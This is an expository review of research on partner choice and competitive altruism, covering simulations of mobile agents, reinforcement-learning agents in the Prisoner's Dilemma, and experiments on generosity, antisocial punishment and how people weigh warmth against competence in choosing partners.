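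Geoffroy and colleagues suggest that flexible choosiness could explain why people who cooperate seem to consider whether help is worth the burden on the helper. Their model shows that this is possible, but not that people's choosiness varies with their own generosity in the way this explanation requires.

### When there is nothing better to do

In these models, an individual that finds a partner can always cooperate with it, but animals that hunt together also need prey. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021) argue in *Nothing better to do* that this extra requirement explains why biologists have found so little partner choice in group hunting and other joint activities within animal species.

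Ecoffet and colleagues simulated 100 individuals choosing among food patches. In each time step, an individual looks at how many others are on each patch and how cooperative they have just been, then goes to the patch it ranks highest. It cannot adjust its own cooperation to that of the others, which excludes partner control. They also added random differences in cooperativeness, since without variation there would be nothing to choose between.

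With the payoffs Ecoffet and colleagues used, a patch is best for two individuals, and a third cuts every payoff by 39%. The two face the usual social dilemma, because the selfish level of effort is 5 and the level that is best for the pair is 10. Two selfish individuals get 37.5 each and two cooperators get 50 each, but when a selfish individual is paired with a cooperator, the selfish one gets 62.5 and the cooperator gets 25.

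After 1,500 generations, cooperation had evolved only if there were at least 50 patches, enough for all 100 individuals to live in pairs. With fewer patches, individuals crowded together because they had nowhere better to go. A cooperative individual was worse off if it attracted another companion, so selection did not favour attracting companions.

When Ecoffet and colleagues held the number of patches at 20 and varied the number of individuals, cooperation evolved only at intermediate numbers. It failed to evolve with about two individuals because there was nobody to choose from, and with more than 40 because the patches were overcrowded. Adding patches raised the upper limit.

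The market prediction that a surplus of candidates improves their offers needs qualifying when patches are scarce. Potential partners are then plentiful, but choosers don't want more of them. An individual lacks a second opportunity to turn to, so its outside option is poor however many others are around.

Cooperation did not evolve when the best group size was three or more. In a larger group, one individual's effort has little effect on how attractive the group is, so individuals have less reason to make that effort to attract others.

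Cooperation also fell as the cost of moving between patches rose, because individuals could less easily abandon a cheat that joined them. In Aktipis's model, a higher search cost instead hurt defectors. The models probably differ because of what individuals know about potential partners. Walk Away players learn that a partner is a defector only after it has cheated them, so a low search cost lets a cheat find new victims quickly. Ecoffet's individuals can see how cooperative a patch is before they join it or return to it, which makes serial cheating harder, so the cost of moving mainly hinders escape. Pires, Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism*, also found that movement cost and the shape of the network were the two main influences on whether cooperation evolved among mobile individuals.

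Ecoffet and colleagues apply the result to lionesses, which often hunt in groups larger than would be best for them, and to chimpanzees, which do not seem to share meat according to who helped in the hunt. They also suggest that humans cooperate more because our skills let us use more kinds of resources, which gives us more joint projects to choose from. This is a reasonable idea, but the simulation tests only the part about the number of opportunities, because it does not model intelligence.

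### People who can change partners

Experiments with people have directly tested the effect of being able to leave a partner. David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis (2011) had volunteers play a cooperation game in a network, where each player dealt with those they had a tie to. Cooperation lasted when players could change their ties frequently, but not when they could do so only rarely.

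In the models, a defector earns less when its partner can leave sooner. Suppose a relationship between two cooperators would last ten rounds and earn each of them 20 points. A defector whose partner cooperates until it can leave would earn 3 points if the partner can leave after one round, but 21 if the partner must stay for seven.

Freedom to move is not enough to sustain cooperation, however. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid with empty spaces they could move into. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because those at the edges would no longer let defectors cheat them. Unlike a player in a network, who can cut a tie to a defector and keep the others, a player who moves away from a defector on a grid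 also leaves cooperative neighbours behind, and the defector can follow.

Why changeable ties help is also uncertain. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, point out that the earlier results fit two explanations. Selfish people may cooperate strategically to attract and keep good partners. Or the effect may depend on people who already care about others and who attract more cooperative partners than egoists do. Melamed and colleagues expected the second explanation to be right. The two are hard to separate because an ordinary sample will contain both kinds of people. Experiments with computer agents can at least show whether selfish agents could learn to cooperate in this way, because their designers set their goals.

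### Selfish agents that learn to choose

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to prefer those that brought more reward. Each agent's only reward was its own score in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got 4 while the cooperator got 0.

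Every agent could see what the others had done in their last game. At the start of each round, each agent selected one partner, who could not refuse. When a random draw selected partners instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When the agents made the selection, they learned to cooperate, but only after about 15,000 episodes of training and several changes of behaviour:

1. At first nearly all agents defected. They had not yet learned whom to select, so an agent that cooperated did not attract partners.
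2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to select agents that had cooperated, and they exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents learned to retaliate against defectors, so exploitation became less rewarding.
4. By about 10,000 episodes, 90% of the agents selected had cooperated in their last game, and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome. Most agents eventually played something like tit-for-tat.

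In the second phase, the ability to choose partners hurt cooperators because it sent defectors to them. Choice alone was not enough to make cooperation stable; agents also had to retaliate. This is evidence for partner choice and partner control working together.

Defecting against a defector also made an agent less likely to be selected in the next round, because others saw only that its last action was a defection, not why it had defected. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and benefited when retaliators punished defectors. They earned the most during the third phase, when inequality was greatest. But Anastassacos and colleagues point out that without enough retaliators, exploiters would threaten this cooperation.

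The agents also needed some random behaviour. They took a random action in 5% of their games and selected a random partner 10% of the time. When their actions were less random, they never reached the cooperative phase, even with twice as much training. With more randomness, they passed through the phases faster but ended up cooperating less. Random actions seem to act like the immigrants in Foster and Kokko's simulations, producing an occasional cooperator for others to find when everyone is defecting.

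### Why learners have to differ

Simulations show that an outcome can happen, but not exactly when. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, proved when selection makes selfish learners more cooperative. Each of their agents has a probability of cooperating. An agent plays several rounds and then adjusts its probability according to the rewards it received. After each round, a fixed rule decides whether the pair stays together. If not, the agent gets a random new partner. Russell and colleagues concentrate on two rules:

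- **Out-for-Tat:** the partners stay together only if both cooperated.
- **Reverse Out-for-Tat:** the partners stay together only if both defected.

Two Walk Away players would separate in the same circumstances as under Out-for-Tat. The reverse rule breaks up every cooperative pair but keeps defectors with each other, and Russell and colleagues found that over two rounds it rewards cooperation exactly as much as the original rule.

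Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A random partner cooperates half the time. A partner that has just cooperated is probably one of the more cooperative agents, and has an 82% chance of cooperating again. One that has just defected has only an 18% chance of cooperating next time.

| | Partner's chance of cooperating next round, if the agent cooperates now | Partner's chance of cooperating next round, if the agent defects now |
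|---|---|---|
| **Out-for-Tat** | 66% | 50% |
| **Reverse Out-for-Tat** | 50% | 34% |

Under Out-for-Tat, an agent that cooperates has a 50% chance of keeping a partner that cooperates 82% of the time. Otherwise it gets a random partner, which cooperates 66% of the time on average. An agent that defects always gets a random partner. Under the reverse rule, an agent that cooperates always gets a random partner, while one that defects has a 50% chance of keeping a partner that cooperates only 18% of the time.

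The advantage of cooperating is 16 percentage points under both rules, the same as the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating (0.16). Russell and colleagues show that the two are always equal, so cooperating brings an advantage only if agents differ in how likely they are to cooperate. If every agent cooperated half the time, the variance would be zero. A partner that had just cooperated would be no more likely than a stranger to cooperate again, so keeping it would bring no advantage.

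Let b be the value of a partner's cooperation and c the cost of one's own. Over two rounds, cooperation increases if b × the variance in agents' cooperativeness is greater than 2c, because an agent that becomes more cooperative bears the cost in both rounds. The variance is at most 0.25, when half the agents always cooperate and half never do, so b must be more than eight times c. Russell and colleagues state a looser condition, more than four times. The benefit of 3 and cost of 1 used in earlier examples would not be enough. In longer games b can be smaller relative to c, because an agent has more rounds in which to benefit from a good partner. If partners always stay together or always separate, cooperating brings no advantage to offset its cost, and everyone ends up defecting.

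Even when the condition holds, average behaviour never reaches full cooperation. As agents become more cooperative, the variance among them falls, and cooperation stops increasing when b × variance equals 2c. Selection also reduces the variation it depends on in Foster and Kokko's mutualism, but there cooperation collapses instead of levelling off.

That calculation describes the average agent and leaves out chance. Real learners respond to the partners and rewards they happen to get, so their behavior diverges. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with b at 3 and c at 0.1, and found that a group of cooperators could form even when all the agents started by cooperating half the time, provided they learned fast enough for chance to make them different. Slower learners stayed closer to the average, and no such group formed. In one set of simulations the agents started with a variance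 of 0.05, less than the 0.067 the formula requires, and a group of cooperators still formed. Over time the population tended to split into agents that nearly always cooperated and agents that nearly always defected.

With random variation included, the proof guarantees that cooperation will increase at first if the variance is high enough and learning is slow enough, but not that it will last. The agents never compare candidates, so the rules amount to partner switching rather than full partner choice. Russell and colleagues imposed the rules in this analysis, but they cite other work in which agents learned for themselves when to leave a partner. Those agents adopted Out-for-Tat, which protected them from exploitation.

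## Competitive altruism

The learning agents in these simulations had to cooperate by chance before they learned that cooperation attracted partners. People who know they are being compared can immediately try to look better than the other candidates. Competitive altruism means being more generous than rivals in order to be chosen as a partner. Hammerstein and Noë describe it as a contest to be the "best Samaritan" on the block, not just a good one.

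Roberts (1998) named the strategy in *Competitive altruism*. He argued that altruism can escalate when models of reciprocity also allow individuals to differ in generosity and choose their partners. Most researchers who took up the idea have studied humans, but *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* reports the same behaviour in another ape.

### Compete first, pair off later

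In Roberts's two-stage process, individuals first help others while everyone watches, then pair off for longer partnerships. Since everybody wants a generous partner, the most generous can choose whom they pair with, and they tend to choose each other. If potential partners also differ in some other way, such as wealth or health, the most generous get the wealthiest or healthiest partners.

Suppose that Ann gives 8 points a round, Ben 6, Carla 3 and Dan 1, each while the others watch, and that the recipient gets 2 points for every point given. Ann and Ben pair up, which leaves Carla with Dan. If all four keep giving the same amounts, Carla gives 3 points a round and receives 2.

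Carla would have done much better by giving 7 in the first stage. She would have displaced Ben and received gifts from Ann worth 16 points a round, for a net gain of 9 instead of a loss of 1. Ben would then be paired with Dan and lose 4 points a round, despite being as generous as before. So he has a reason to give more than 7, and Carla then has a reason to outdo him. How far this can go depends on factors such as how difficult it is to search for partners and how much candidates differ, as in the models of runaway cooperation described earlier.

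The weakest assumption in the example is that people keep giving as much once they have a partner. Someone who gave 7 only so that Ann would choose them could stop as soon as the pair formed.

### Who repays the giver

In direct reciprocity, the recipient repays the helper, and in indirect reciprocity, a third party who knows of the help does. In competitive altruism, the helper also benefits through a third party, but one who is looking for a partner. If Ann helps Ben while Carla watches, Carla picks Ann as a business partner because she expects to earn more with Ann than with anyone else available.

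*The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) points out that in indirect reciprocity, the helper benefits because an observer gives something up to reward them. The theory then has to explain why observers do this. Under competitive altruism, an observer who chooses the helper as a partner need not give up anything. *Why humans might help strangers* notes that a place in a productive relationship, such as raising children together, may be enough to make up for the original help.

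Partner choice and indirect reciprocity also differ in how much a rival matters. A good name can earn help from many people, and in the standard models of indirect reciprocity one person's good name takes nothing away from another's. Partnerships are scarcer. When Carla has room for only one partner, Ann will lose the place to Dan if he is more generous. In *Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity*, Sylwester and Roberts compared how well the two mechanisms restore cooperation in a social dilemma and concluded that partner choice, like indirect reciprocity, can restore it.

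### Why generosity is relative

In *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans*, Barclay (2013) starts from the observation that someone who gives $5 looks generous next to people who give $2 and mean next to people who give $10. A person's market value depends on the benefits they are able and willing to provide, and choosers can only judge generosity by comparing rivals. Barclay divides participation in such a market into three tasks: choosing partners, competing for them and keeping them.

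For the last two tasks, his work with others suggests two tactics besides outbidding:

- **Suppressing rivals:** a candidate can make its rivals give less, or make them look worse.
- **Raising the cost of leaving:** partners can do things that make it expensive to replace each other. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, mentions long courtships, initiation rituals, legal contracts, shared secrets and living together.

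Relative judgement can push giving past the point where it does the recipient much good. Suppose two people compete for one partner, who is worth 10 points to either of them. The chooser picks whoever has given more, or tosses a coin if they have given the same, and neither gets a gift back. One candidate's expected payoff then depends on the rival's gift as follows:

| Rival's gift | Payoff from giving nothing | Payoff from matching the rival | Payoff from giving 1 more |
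|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

In every row, the candidate does best by giving 1 point more than the rival. If the contest stops with gifts of 8 and 9, the two candidates have given away 17 points in total for a partnership worth 10. The recipient's needs play no part in the calculation. A sick neighbour may have no use for a third pot of soup in one evening, but it could still change whom she regards as a friend.

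Debove, André and Baumard (2015) observe in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* that, in experiments where people divide money, those competing for a partner become either over-generous or over-selfish rather than moderately more generous.

### Giving in order to be chosen

A person who gives more in public may be competing for a partner, or may only dislike looking mean. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner choice creates competitive altruism in humans*, designed an experiment that can separate these motives. Two players could each give any sum up to $10, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. A third player, who had taken no part so far, then joined one of the two for another game. The experiment had three versions:

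- **Private giving:** chance decided whom the third player joined, and the third player did not know what either had given.
- **Observed giving:** chance decided, but the third player knew.
- **Giving before a choice:** the third player knew, and chose.

If people give more when they are observed than in private, the increase is the effect of an audience. If they give even more when the observer can choose a partner, the further increase is the effect of competing to be chosen. Barclay and Willer found this further increase.

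Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, repeated the three conditions online with different games. One participant divided 50 cents with a stranger, either equally or by keeping 45 cents. A third party, who had another 50 cents, could spend up to 45 of it on a stranger who had received only 5. About half of the 902 third parties could instead spend the money on punishing the unfair participant. One third party from each pair then played a Trust Game, in which a bystander could send the third party up to 30 cents, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the third party decided how much to return.

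Third parties spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would learn what they had done, and about 8 cents more when the bystander would also choose between them. The 3-cent difference, the part due to competition, was not statistically significant. This result fails to replicate Barclay and Willer, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that competition has no effect. Its margin of error includes a competition effect of 5 cents, which would be as large as the effect of being watched.

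Generosity would have been an effective way to compete, since the bystander chose the more helpful candidate in 63 of the 65 cases where the two had given different amounts of help. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small or too uncertain to encourage competition. In the earlier experiment the chosen player received new money at the start of the second game, whereas here they got only what the bystander decided to send.

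Uncertainty is the more likely reason, given the amounts involved. Bystanders sent 18 cents on average, which became 54 after tripling, so a third party who planned to return half would have kept 27. Moving from an even chance of selection to near certainty was therefore worth about 13 cents, enough to justify outbidding a rival by a few cents. But third parties could not know in advance how much bystanders would send, or how consistently they would favour the more helpful candidate. About a third of the third parties also failed a question about the rules, although excluding them did not change the result.

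Punishing an unfair participant attracted partners less reliably than helping did. Bystanders chose the heavier punisher in only 36 of 56 cases. They had reason to give punishment less weight, because failing to punish was a weaker predictor of a third party's behavior in the Trust Game than failing to help. Batistoni and colleagues count this against indirect reciprocity. People who choose partners for their own benefit should pay more attention to the more informative act, but it is less clear why people who reward good deeds would do so.

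Outside the laboratory, people choosing partners often learn about others' generosity second-hand. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, players could send messages about each other between rounds. Players cooperated more when they could be selected, and cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors did.

### Whether the generous come out ahead

Generosity that attracts a partner benefits the giver only if the partnership is worth more than what was given. Sylwester and Roberts tested this in *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games*. They used a public goods game, in which each member of a group can pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Players could then choose partners for another cooperative game. Those who had paid more into the pot were more popular as partners, and they gained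 more from better partnerships than they had given up.

*It Pays to be Nice* (2021) describes three experiments that tested the effect of choice more directly. The experimenters first measured how cooperative each person was. They then randomly assigned people to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either mutually chosen or randomly drawn partners. Anyone who failed to find a partner in a period had to leave the group. Mutual choice enabled cooperators to earn more than free riders. Because assignment was random, cooperators could not have produced this result by seeking out the markets that suited them.

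But generous individuals may still lose when competition is fierce. In the earlier example of two rivals for a partnership worth 10 points, the one who gives 9 wins the partnership and gains only 1 point, while the one who gives 8 loses all 8.

### Rival donors on fundraising pages

In *Competitive helping in online giving*, Raihani and Smith (2015) tested whether people who sponsored runners in the 2014 London Marathon competed with one another. Each runner's web page showed donors a photograph of the runner and what earlier donors had given. Nearly all the donors knew the runner personally. Paid raters in the United States scored the runners' attractiveness from the photographs, and Raihani and Smith analysed the 2,561 pages with usable scores.

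They examined what happened after a large gift, which they defined as one of more than £50 and at least twice the average on the page so far. They could infer the donor's sex from the name for 668 of these gifts, 420 from men and 248 from women. For each, they compared up to 15 later gifts with the average of up to ten earlier ones, analysing male and female donors separately.

After a large gift, men gave £9.61 more than earlier male donors had. If the runner was a woman in the most attractive quarter and the large gift came from another man, they gave a further £28.35. These increases are large compared with the average gift on the pages, which was about £30. Women did not respond this way to a large gift from another woman on an attractive man's page.

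Donors also influence each other without competing. *Attractive fundraisers and alpha male donors spur bidding wars*, published in The Conversation, describes earlier work in which a gift of £100 or more raised later gifts by about £10 on average. On a page where people had been giving £30, a first small gift of £10 lowered later gifts towards £20. Donors may therefore treat earlier gifts as a guide to the right amount. This could account for the £9.61, but it doesn't explain why men respond about four times as strongly in one particular situation.

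The study mainly adds evidence that people respond to a specific rival's gift, whereas the experiments with a chooser show only that people give more when they expect a comparison. But the evidence is observational, and only a fraction of the 420 large gifts from men involve the crucial situation. Allowing for sampling error, the extra £28.35 could be anything from about £13 to £44. The data end with the donation, so they do not show whether the bigger donors gained anything from the runner. Raihani and Smith leave that question open and add that donors need not be aware that they are competing.

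### Attacks on generous rivals

A candidate who cannot or will not outbid a rival may try to bring the rival down. Researchers call the punishment of cooperators "antisocial punishment", and they observed it long before they connected it with partner choice. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games in 16 participant pools around the world. In some pools, people punished only those who contributed little. In others, they punished high contributors just as much, and in some, antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment otherwise produces. According to "Why we sometimes hate the good guy" in *The Conversation*, about 20% of all punishment in such studies falls on the most cooperative members of the group.

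Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why hate the good guy*, tested whether people punish generous group members to compete for partners. Groups of four played five rounds of a game in which players could donate money to a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally, so each donated dollar returned 50 cents to the donor. After each round, a player could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 away from another player. Half of the groups also had an observer, who watched each round and then chose one of the four as a partner for a Trust Game.

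Players punished high contributors more in groups with an observer. Pleasant and Barclay report that differences in donations, in the punishment of low contributors or in players' understanding of the game could not explain this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Making Us Look Bad!*, donations rose from round to round in groups without an observer but not in competing groups. Competition for a partner thus did not produce the increase in generosity that Barclay and Willer had seen. The results probably differed because Barclay and Willer's players could not harm each other.

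Attacking a rival does not obviously leave a player with more money than matching the rival's donation. Suppose a player donates $5 and a rival donates $8. The player can match the rival by donating $3 more, which costs $1.50 a round after the player's share of the pot. If the player instead frightens the rival into donating $3 less, the player's share of the pot falls by the same $1.50 a round, and the attack costs another $1. An attack makes more sense if the player expects the rival to answer every increase with another. This fits Pleasant and Barclay's interpretation that low cooperators attack to avoid looking bad when high cooperators escalate.

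Competition for partners cannot be the only cause of attacks on high contributors, because such attacks also occur in ordinary public goods games, where nobody chooses a partner afterwards. Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Attacks in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment were also anonymous, and therefore safe. Someone who openly punishes a generous person risks looking bad to people choosing partners, so Pleasant and Barclay expect attacks to be subtler in real life. Criticizing a rival's motives, for instance, would harm the critic's reputation much less than imposing a fine.

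### When the audience leaves

Someone who gives only to win a partner has no reason to give when nobody is watching. Critics can therefore object that the experiments measure only generosity shown for an audience, and that people who choose partners on that basis will find them less generous than they seemed.

The results of Batistoni and colleagues answer part of this objection. Third parties spent an average of 16 cents on help, and the audience and the prospect of selection added only an estimated 5 to 8 cents, so they would probably have given well over half of it unseen. The Trust Game is a better test because no further game followed it. A third party had nothing to gain by returning money, and 403 of the 449 who played understood this. Even so, those who had given more help earlier returned more. But third parties returned an average of 33.4% of the tripled money, which only just repaid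 what bystanders had sent, so a bystander had to pick a better-than-average one to profit.

In his 2025 model, Barclay accepts more of the objection. Help can benefit the helper because others see it or because the helper needs the recipient, and Barclay separates the two. A person who benefits from a partner has a stake in keeping that partner healthy, solvent and nearby, whether or not the partner learns of the help. Partner choice reduces this stake, because losing a partner matters less when the helper can find another.

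Suppose two partners each earn 2 points a round by cooperating, and there is an 80% chance after every round that the partnership will continue. The partnership then lasts five rounds on average and is worth 10 points to each. One partner gets into difficulty, and the other can help, which cuts the risk of losing the partner from 20% to 10%. If nobody sees the help and no replacement exists, helping is worth a tenth of 10 points, or 1 point. If the helper has an even chance of finding an equally good partner, helping is worth only half a point.

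Now suppose that the partner and the possible replacement are both watching, and that both would stop cooperating with someone who refused to help. Refusing then loses both of them, so helping is worth far more, and its value rises with the chance of finding a replacement.

| Chance of finding an equally good partner | Value of helping unseen | Value of helping while watched |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9 |
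| 50% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

In general, unseen help is worthwhile when (1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than a. Here f is the chance of finding a replacement, w is the partner's chance of staying without the help, Δw is how much the help raises that chance, b − c is the gain from each round of cooperation, and a is the cost of the help. The product approaches zero as f approaches 1. Choice increases the value of watched help only if observers are likely enough to hold a refusal against the person who refuses. In the example, that probability has to be more than one half.

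Some evidence supports the idea that people have a stake in their partners. Barclay cites separate experiments he ran with Pleasant, in which people could anonymously help a partner between rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They were more willing to help a cooperative partner if this kept the partner in the game than if it only raised the partner's earnings, and less willing if a good replacement was available. He also cites a 2025 survey in the United States and Japan, in which people with more freedom to change relationships trusted others more in general but were not closer to their friends. He calls this support tentative.

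The objection is strongest where partners are easy to replace and much of what they do is hidden. In a lasting partnership, each partner notices much of what the other does. Barclay suggests that when people discover hidden help by accident, they should value the partner who gave it, since that partner either cares about them or values the relationship enough to help when discovery is unlikely.

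## How choosers judge a partner

Choosers miss much of what a partner does, and they have seen almost none of a candidate's behavior when they first meet. They therefore rely on cues, which are observable traits or acts that they use to predict how a candidate will behave. Past generosity is one cue, and a friendly voice or a strong opinion about right and wrong can also serve as cues.

Partner choice rewards candidates for showing the cue that choosers look for, so it rewards cooperation only to the extent that cooperators show the cue more often than defectors do. Suppose half the candidates are cooperators, and 80% of the cooperators but only 20% of the defectors have a friendly manner. Someone who accepts only friendly candidates gets a cooperator 80% of the time instead of 50%. But a defector who learns to be friendly benefits as much as a friendly cooperator, and gruff cooperators are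 left out. If friendliness spreads to 80% of the defectors, half the friendly candidates are defectors, and choosing by friendliness is no better than choosing at random.

Schniter and Shields (2024) found in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* that people can predict cooperation better than chance. But people also respond to cues that are less closely connected to cooperation. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *The evolutionary reasons behind who we choose as friends*, describes an experiment by Adar Eisenbruch and colleagues in which 156 students each talked for 30 minutes with a stranger of the same sex, then rated the stranger as a potential friend. The strongest independent predictors of the rating were how attractive, how helpful towards others and how dominant the stranger seemed. Attractiveness and dominance might show that a person is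 healthy or influential, but neither is an obvious sign of generosity.

### Willingness and ability

A partner's value depends on both their ability and their willingness to provide benefits, so the most able candidate is not always the best choice. For example, a hunter who catches 10 kg of meat a week and shares a fifth of it provides 2 kg, while one who catches 6 kg and shares half provides 3 kg.

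Psychologists who study first impressions use a similar pair of dimensions. Warmth covers traits such as friendliness and trustworthiness, and competence covers traits such as skill and intelligence. According to *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007), the two account almost entirely for how people characterise one another. Studies of partner choice usually treat warmth as willingness and competence as ability, but the match is imperfect because a friendly person may still be unwilling to share.

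People tend to value a partner's willingness to share above their ability to provide. The Conversation's *Does it really pay to be generous?* describes an experiment by Nichola Raihani and Pat Barclay in which most people preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, even when they knew that the partners' wealth could not change. It also cites evidence from hunter-gatherer societies that a hunter's popularity depends more on sharing meat than on skill at catching it.

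### Why willingness usually counts for more

Fiske and colleagues argue that people put warmth before competence because whether another person means well matters more for survival than whether that person can act on the intention. Eisenbruch and Krasnow (2022), in *Why Warmth Matters More Than Competence*, offer an explanation that does not require warmth to be more important in itself. In their view, our ancestors' potential partners differed more in warmth than in competence, and each partner's warmth was more stable over time than their competence. Both patterns would make warmth the better predictor of a relationship's value.

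For example, suppose the hunters being considered as partners catch between 8 and 12 kg a week and share between 10% and 50% of it, with averages of 10 kg and 30%. An average partner then provides 3 kg a week.

| What the chooser knows | Best candidate on that trait provides | Gain over an average partner |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the catch | 12 kg × 30% = 3.6 kg | 0.6 kg a week |
| Only the share given away | 10 kg × 50% = 5 kg | 2 kg a week |

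The gap widens if generosity lasts longer than an advantage in hunting. If the best hunter's advantage comes from good luck or good health and lasts a month, choosing that hunter gains the chooser 2.4 kg in total, while choosing a partner whose generous disposition lasts a year gains 104 kg.

Eisenbruch and Krasnow support their premises with a broad review of the anthropological literature, and use simulations to show that the conditions they assume could have shaped people's preferences. This makes the account plausible, but nobody can measure how much the warmth of ancestral partners varied. The account also implies that people today should care less about generosity when candidates hardly differ in it, which is easier to test.

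Yuta Kawamura and Barclay tested whether people look for wealth or generosity in a partner in two online studies, which Hedrih (2026) summarises in *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones, unless wealth is highly unequal*. Participants saw how 20 potential partners had shared money in the past. In one group, the partners had about $150 each and gave away between 3% and 56% of it. In the other, they had between $16 and $280 and all gave away about 30%. The dollar amounts given were the same in both groups. Participants then chose a new partner, and could first learn either how wealthy or how generous a candidate was.

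| What participants had seen | Asked about generosity, study 1 (350 people) | Asked about generosity, study 2 (600 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Partners who differed in generosity | 82% | 90% |
| Partners who differed in wealth | 55% | 61% |
| No information about past partners | – | 87% |

The shift is in the direction that Eisenbruch and Krasnow's argument implies, but most participants still asked about generosity when knowing this was almost useless to them. In the group with unequal wealth, a candidate's generosity could change the expected gift by only about $3, while wealth could change it by almost $80. People therefore seem to start with a strong preference for willingness and adjust it too little. A habit formed in other markets, through evolution or experience, would have this effect. The money was hypothetical, though, and a participant who expected the next candidate to differ from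 the previous 20 had a better reason to ask about generosity.

Choosers may also consider their own reputations. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that choosing a willing partner over an able one is a signal to other people. Someone who drops a generous friend for a richer one may seem likely to do the same again.

### When ability should win

By the same reasoning, ability should count for more when candidates differ widely in skill, when their skill is stable, or when the partners' interests coincide, so that a selfish partner has nothing to gain by cheating. Patients, for instance, have more reason to compare surgeons by skill than by friendliness. In a meta-analysis of 212 results, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) found that trust and cooperation were more strongly linked where people's interests conflicted more, which supports the point about interests.

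According to the review *Multiple Reputations*, most experiments until recently examined the two traits separately, which leaves open how people trade one off against the other. Matej Hrkalovic, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Task affordances affect partner preferences*, designed two games to find out. In the trust game, where a partner's trustworthiness matters but cleverness doesn't, each player has 10 units and can give any number of them to the other player, who receives 1.2 times the amount given. If both players give everything, each ends up with 12 units, and if both keep everything, each has 10. A player who keeps everything while the other gives everything ends up with 22.

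In the competence game, each player tries to solve a reasoning problem. If both succeed, they split a pool of money equally. If only one succeeds, each gets a quarter of the pool, and if both fail they get nothing. A partner who solves the problem therefore always adds a quarter of the pool to the other player's payoff. The partner has no opportunity to cheat.

In the first of four studies, 246 people designed an ideal partner for one of the games by dividing a budget among ten traits. For the competence game, they gave competence 22 percentage points more of the budget than trustworthiness. For the trust game, they gave trustworthiness only 2 points more than competence, a difference that could be due to chance. In later studies, participants chose among described candidates. Perceived warmth influenced the choice more in the trust game, and perceived competence more in the competence game.

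Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues report a strong preference for warmth across the four studies. The first study does not fit this pattern well, because its participants spent 29% of their budgets on competence and 18% on trustworthiness overall. One reason may be that participants misjudged the trust game. They rated its emphasis on competence at 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, although intelligence could barely affect the result.

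Clark, Green and Simons (2019), in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, also found that the task matters less than a simple theory would suggest. People who expected to compete against others tended to choose a partner who argued with statistics and seemed competent, while people who expected a social task were more drawn to one who told stories and seemed warm. But the partner who used statistics was chosen more often overall and was about equally popular for both tasks. Warmth and competence each improved a candidate's chances whatever the task.

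These participants judged written descriptions or messages. In *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025), 279 people held three-minute online conversations with several strangers before choosing. Again, each trait predicted choices better in the game where it mattered. Facial movements and features of the voice, which software measured from the recordings, predicted how warm a person seemed to their conversation partner, but not how competent. Impressions of warmth thus rest partly on things like smiles and tone of voice, which a selfish person can also produce.

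### Signals that a cheat cannot afford

A signal is a cue that a candidate produces to influence choosers. It is honest if the candidates who send it are better partners than those who don't. Honest signals can last if sending one is worthwhile for cooperators but not for defectors, which can happen because cooperators gain more from sending it or because they lose less by sending it.

A chooser might accept only candidates who have made a gift to a stranger. With the payoffs used earlier, an accepted cooperator earns 2 points a round, or 10 points if the partnership lasts five rounds. A defector earns 3 points in the first round, and then the chooser leaves.

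| Cost of the gift | Cooperator's net gain | Defector's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | −1 |

If giving the gift means losing 2 points, defectors gain by giving too, so the chooser learns nothing from it. If it means losing 4, only cooperators gain by giving, so the chooser can recognize them by the gift. The same is true for any loss between 3 and 10 points. Both types lose the same amount by giving, but cooperators gain more from the partnership because theirs lasts longer.

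How large a gift must be to deter faking depends on how quickly the chooser notices cheating. A defector that can exploit the chooser for two rounds earns 6 points, so it comes out ahead even after giving up 4 points for the gift. Choosers who notice cheating quickly can therefore rely on smaller gifts as signals.

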